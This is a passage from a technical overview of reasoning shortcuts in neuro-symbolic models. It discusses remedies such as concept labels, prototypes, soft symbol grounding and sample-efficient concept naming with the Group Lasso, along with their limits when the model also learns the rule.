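| The correct value of the 4 | 6 |
| The products | 4 |
| The products and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| The correct values of the 4 and the 3 | 1 |
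| Two more examples with sums: 5 and 5, 5 and 3 | 1 |

A second task helps little if it ignores the same differences as the first. More examples of the first task can be just as effective as a second task. For example, if the task is to add digits, adding a pair of 5s with the sum 10 fixes the value of 5 and, through the other sums, every other value.

The digit task seems to need few concept labels because a single extractor reads all the digits, so one labelled 4 applies to every 4. A flexible extractor that processes a whole street scene at once can still be wrong on unlabelled combinations of concepts, and the 21 concepts in BDD-OIA could form about 2.1 million combinations.

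The ban on repeated values is an idealised version of reconstruction training, in which a second network must rebuild the image from the concepts and a description of its style. If a 2 and a 5 have the same concept value, that network lacks the information to draw the right digit. But it can rebuild the image perfectly from wrong values if each digit has a different one. For the car, perfect reconstruction would rule out only the shortcuts that merge scenes, so the swap would remain. Rebuilding a street scene is also much harder than rebuilding a digit.

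Contrastive training is easier to apply. It trains the extractor to give an image and a slightly altered copy the same concepts, and to push the concepts of different images apart. This also discourages merging, but nobody has proved that it reduces the number of shortcuts. The alterations must be chosen carefully, because rotating a digit can turn it into something else.

### Anchoring concepts to examples

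Prototypes need only a few concept labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a network that maps each image to a point in an embedding space. The prototype $\mathbf c_c$ of a concept value $c$ is the average point of its labelled examples, and the probability that an image with point $\mathbf z$ has this value is

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\|\mathbf z - \mathbf c_c\|^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\|\mathbf z - \mathbf c_{c'}\|^2)}.$$

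If the only options are 3 and 8, and the squared distances from the image's point to their prototypes are 1 and 3, the network assigns 3 a probability of 0.88. When the network's prediction violates the rule, training moves the image's point, and nearby prototypes influence the move more than distant ones. An ordinary network would instead change its answer in whatever way satisfies the rule.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that prototypes reduce the number of deterministic shortcuts, assuming that all images with the same concept value lie closest to the same prototype. That prototype could be the wrong one, but a labelled example of a value rules this out for that value. According to the overview, one labelled example per value therefore reduces the count as much as labelling every image. Much of the reduction comes from the assumption, which already excludes an extractor that recognises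 some 3s but not others.

With one labelled example per concept value, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4% to 96% on a digit task and from 25% to 94% on a simple-shapes task. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report improvements on real dashcam images, but according to the overview, prototypes did not prevent all shortcuts there.

Their method still needs a loss function designed for each task's rule. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, September 2026) replaces this loss function with a stored list of valid solutions. If two digits add up to 10, for example, the candidates include (1, 9), (2, 8) and (3, 7). The new method keeps several candidates for each training example, occasionally replaces one with another valid solution, and gives more weight to those that match the prototypes. The network then learns to predict the weighted average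 of the candidates.

The training data were pairs of digits that were both even or both odd, labelled with their sum, and the test data were pairs of one even and one odd digit. An earlier method, "soft grounding", which searches the valid solutions without prototypes, identified 27% of digits correctly. Prototypes with a designed loss reached 85% and the new method reached 96%, although both varied considerably between runs. On small Sudoku boards, both prototype methods reached about 99%.

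In the Sudoku model of Galván-López and colleagues, keeping several candidate solutions seems to matter at least as much as having labelled examples. Digit accuracy fell to 90% without the labelled examples and to 73% when the method kept only one candidate solution. The score for judging whether a board was valid fell to 32% and 3% respectively. The paper nevertheless says that removing the labelled examples did the most damage. The method also needs a known rule and a representative list of solutions, which may be hard to produce for an open-ended task.

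### When the model also learns the rule

Several of these remedies fail when the inference layer is learned. The table combines the proofs reviewed in the overview with the theory and experiments of Bortolotti and colleagues.

| Strategy | Proof of fewer shortcuts under a fixed rule | Limitation with a learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Yes | The rule can still be wrong for missing combinations |
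| Extra tasks | Yes | A flexible extractor can still recode the combinations |
| Prototypes | Yes, if concepts form separate clusters | They don't constrain the rule |
| Processing objects separately | Yes | Joint shortcuts remained in the experiments |
| Reconstruction | Yes, if concepts and style are separate | No better concepts or rules in the experiments |
| Contrastive training | No | Less merging, but no better concepts or rules |
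| Spreading predictions evenly over concepts | No | No better concepts or rules in the experiments |

Bortolotti and colleagues tested the last three strategies on digit parity and on computer-generated scenes. Even combined, they did not improve the concepts or the learned rule. Labelling concepts did help, but the biased sum-parity experiment showed that neither concept labels nor teaching the layer the right answers is enough alone. Nobody knows whether a stronger remedy exists that needs neither kind of label.

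### Naming recovered concepts with a few labels

If a guarantee leaves only the order of the concepts and a one-to-one recoding of each undetermined, a user only has to find out which coordinate represents which concept and how to convert its values. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) analyzes how many labels this takes.

Suppose a representation has $d$ coordinates and we have $n$ examples with labels $C_i$ for concept $i$. Describe each coordinate by $p$ features, such as its value or pieces of a curve, and put them in a matrix $\Phi$. The estimator fits weights $\beta$ by minimising

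$$\frac1n\|C_i - \Phi\beta\|^2 + \lambda\sqrt p\,\sum_{j=1}^d \|\beta^j\|,$$

where $\beta^j$ contains all the weights for coordinate $j$. This penalty, called the Group Lasso, tends to set all of a coordinate's weights to zero together, so that few coordinates remain for each concept.

A matching step then assigns each concept a different coordinate to make the total size of the chosen weights as large as possible. Suppose the weights for "red light" have size 0.9 on coordinate 1 and 0.1 on coordinate 2, and those for "pedestrian" have sizes 0.6 and 0.5. Picking the largest weight for each concept separately would assign coordinate 1 to both. Matching assigns coordinate 1 to "red light" and coordinate 2 to "pedestrian", because 0.9 + 0.5 is more than 0.1 + 0.6.

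Fokkema and colleagues prove that all the weights are accurate to within $E$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$n \ge \frac{64\,c^2\sigma^2\big(p + \sqrt{8p\log(d/\delta)} + 8\log(d/\delta)\big)}{E^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the label noise, and $c$ grows as the allowed correlation between coordinates increases. The matching is correct if $E$ is less than half the size of every concept's true weights. The bound is about 2,500 labelled examples for ten concepts with one feature each, true weights of size 1, $\sigma = 0.1$, a 5% chance of failure and correlations below 0.036. For 1,000 concepts it is only about 4,500, because it grows logarithmically with the number of concepts.

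The theorem assumes that the representation has already recovered the concepts perfectly, up to order and recoding. It also assumes that the chosen features can express each recoding, and that features of different coordinates have correlations below about 0.07 in the labelled sample. With 100 labelled examples, even independent coordinates have correlations of around 0.1 by chance, so the theorem can't explain success with very few labels. A second version of the estimator allows more flexible recodings, but its guarantee holds only as the number of labels goes to infinity.

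The experiments used representations from existing methods. The table gives the share of concepts that the linear estimator matched to the wrong coordinate, and the share of variance ($R^2$) that its predictions explained with 10,000 labels. DMS-VAE relies on sparse effects of actions, iVAE is the method of Khemakhem and colleagues, and CITRIS-VAE learns from sequences of images.

| Representation | 10 labels | 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | $R^2$ |
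|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE, simulated data | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| iVAE, simulated data | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| CITRIS-VAE, images of objects | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| iVAE, images of objects | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

Twenty labels were enough for the best representation, far fewer than the bound suggests. But a match can be correct even when the representation doesn't contain the concept. On the simulated data, iVAE eventually had no matching errors, although its coordinates explained only 28% of the variance. The researchers defined the correct match there as the one with the highest correlations on test data, which exists even for poor coordinates. A user should therefore also check how well each matched coordinate predicts its concept on new examples. If an extractor has merged pedestrians with red lights, the matching step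 will still assign a coordinate to "pedestrian", but that coordinate will predict poorly whenever the two occur separately.

### What a foundation model would require

To use this estimator on a foundation model, we would first need coordinates that each represent one concept. Next-token prediction doesn't guarantee such coordinates, because it leaves at least a linear map undetermined. Pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts, or a sparse autoencoder, might separate the concepts, but only if their assumptions hold.

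The limit on correlations is a bigger obstacle than the number of coordinates, because related concepts tend to occur together. Going from ten coordinates to 65,000, roughly the size of some sparse autoencoders, would multiply the bound on labels by only about 2.5 if everything else stayed the same. The labelled examples would also have to include unusual combinations, such as harmless requests that contain the word "kill", and some of these would have to be kept for testing.

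Counting shortcuts would require a narrower task. A developer could have the model output a fixed list of concepts and feed them to a program with a known rule, as Stein and colleagues did for leaves and family relationships. The developer could then count the ways to remap the concepts without changing the program's answers. The count would apply to those concepts in that task, not to the rest of the model's representation.
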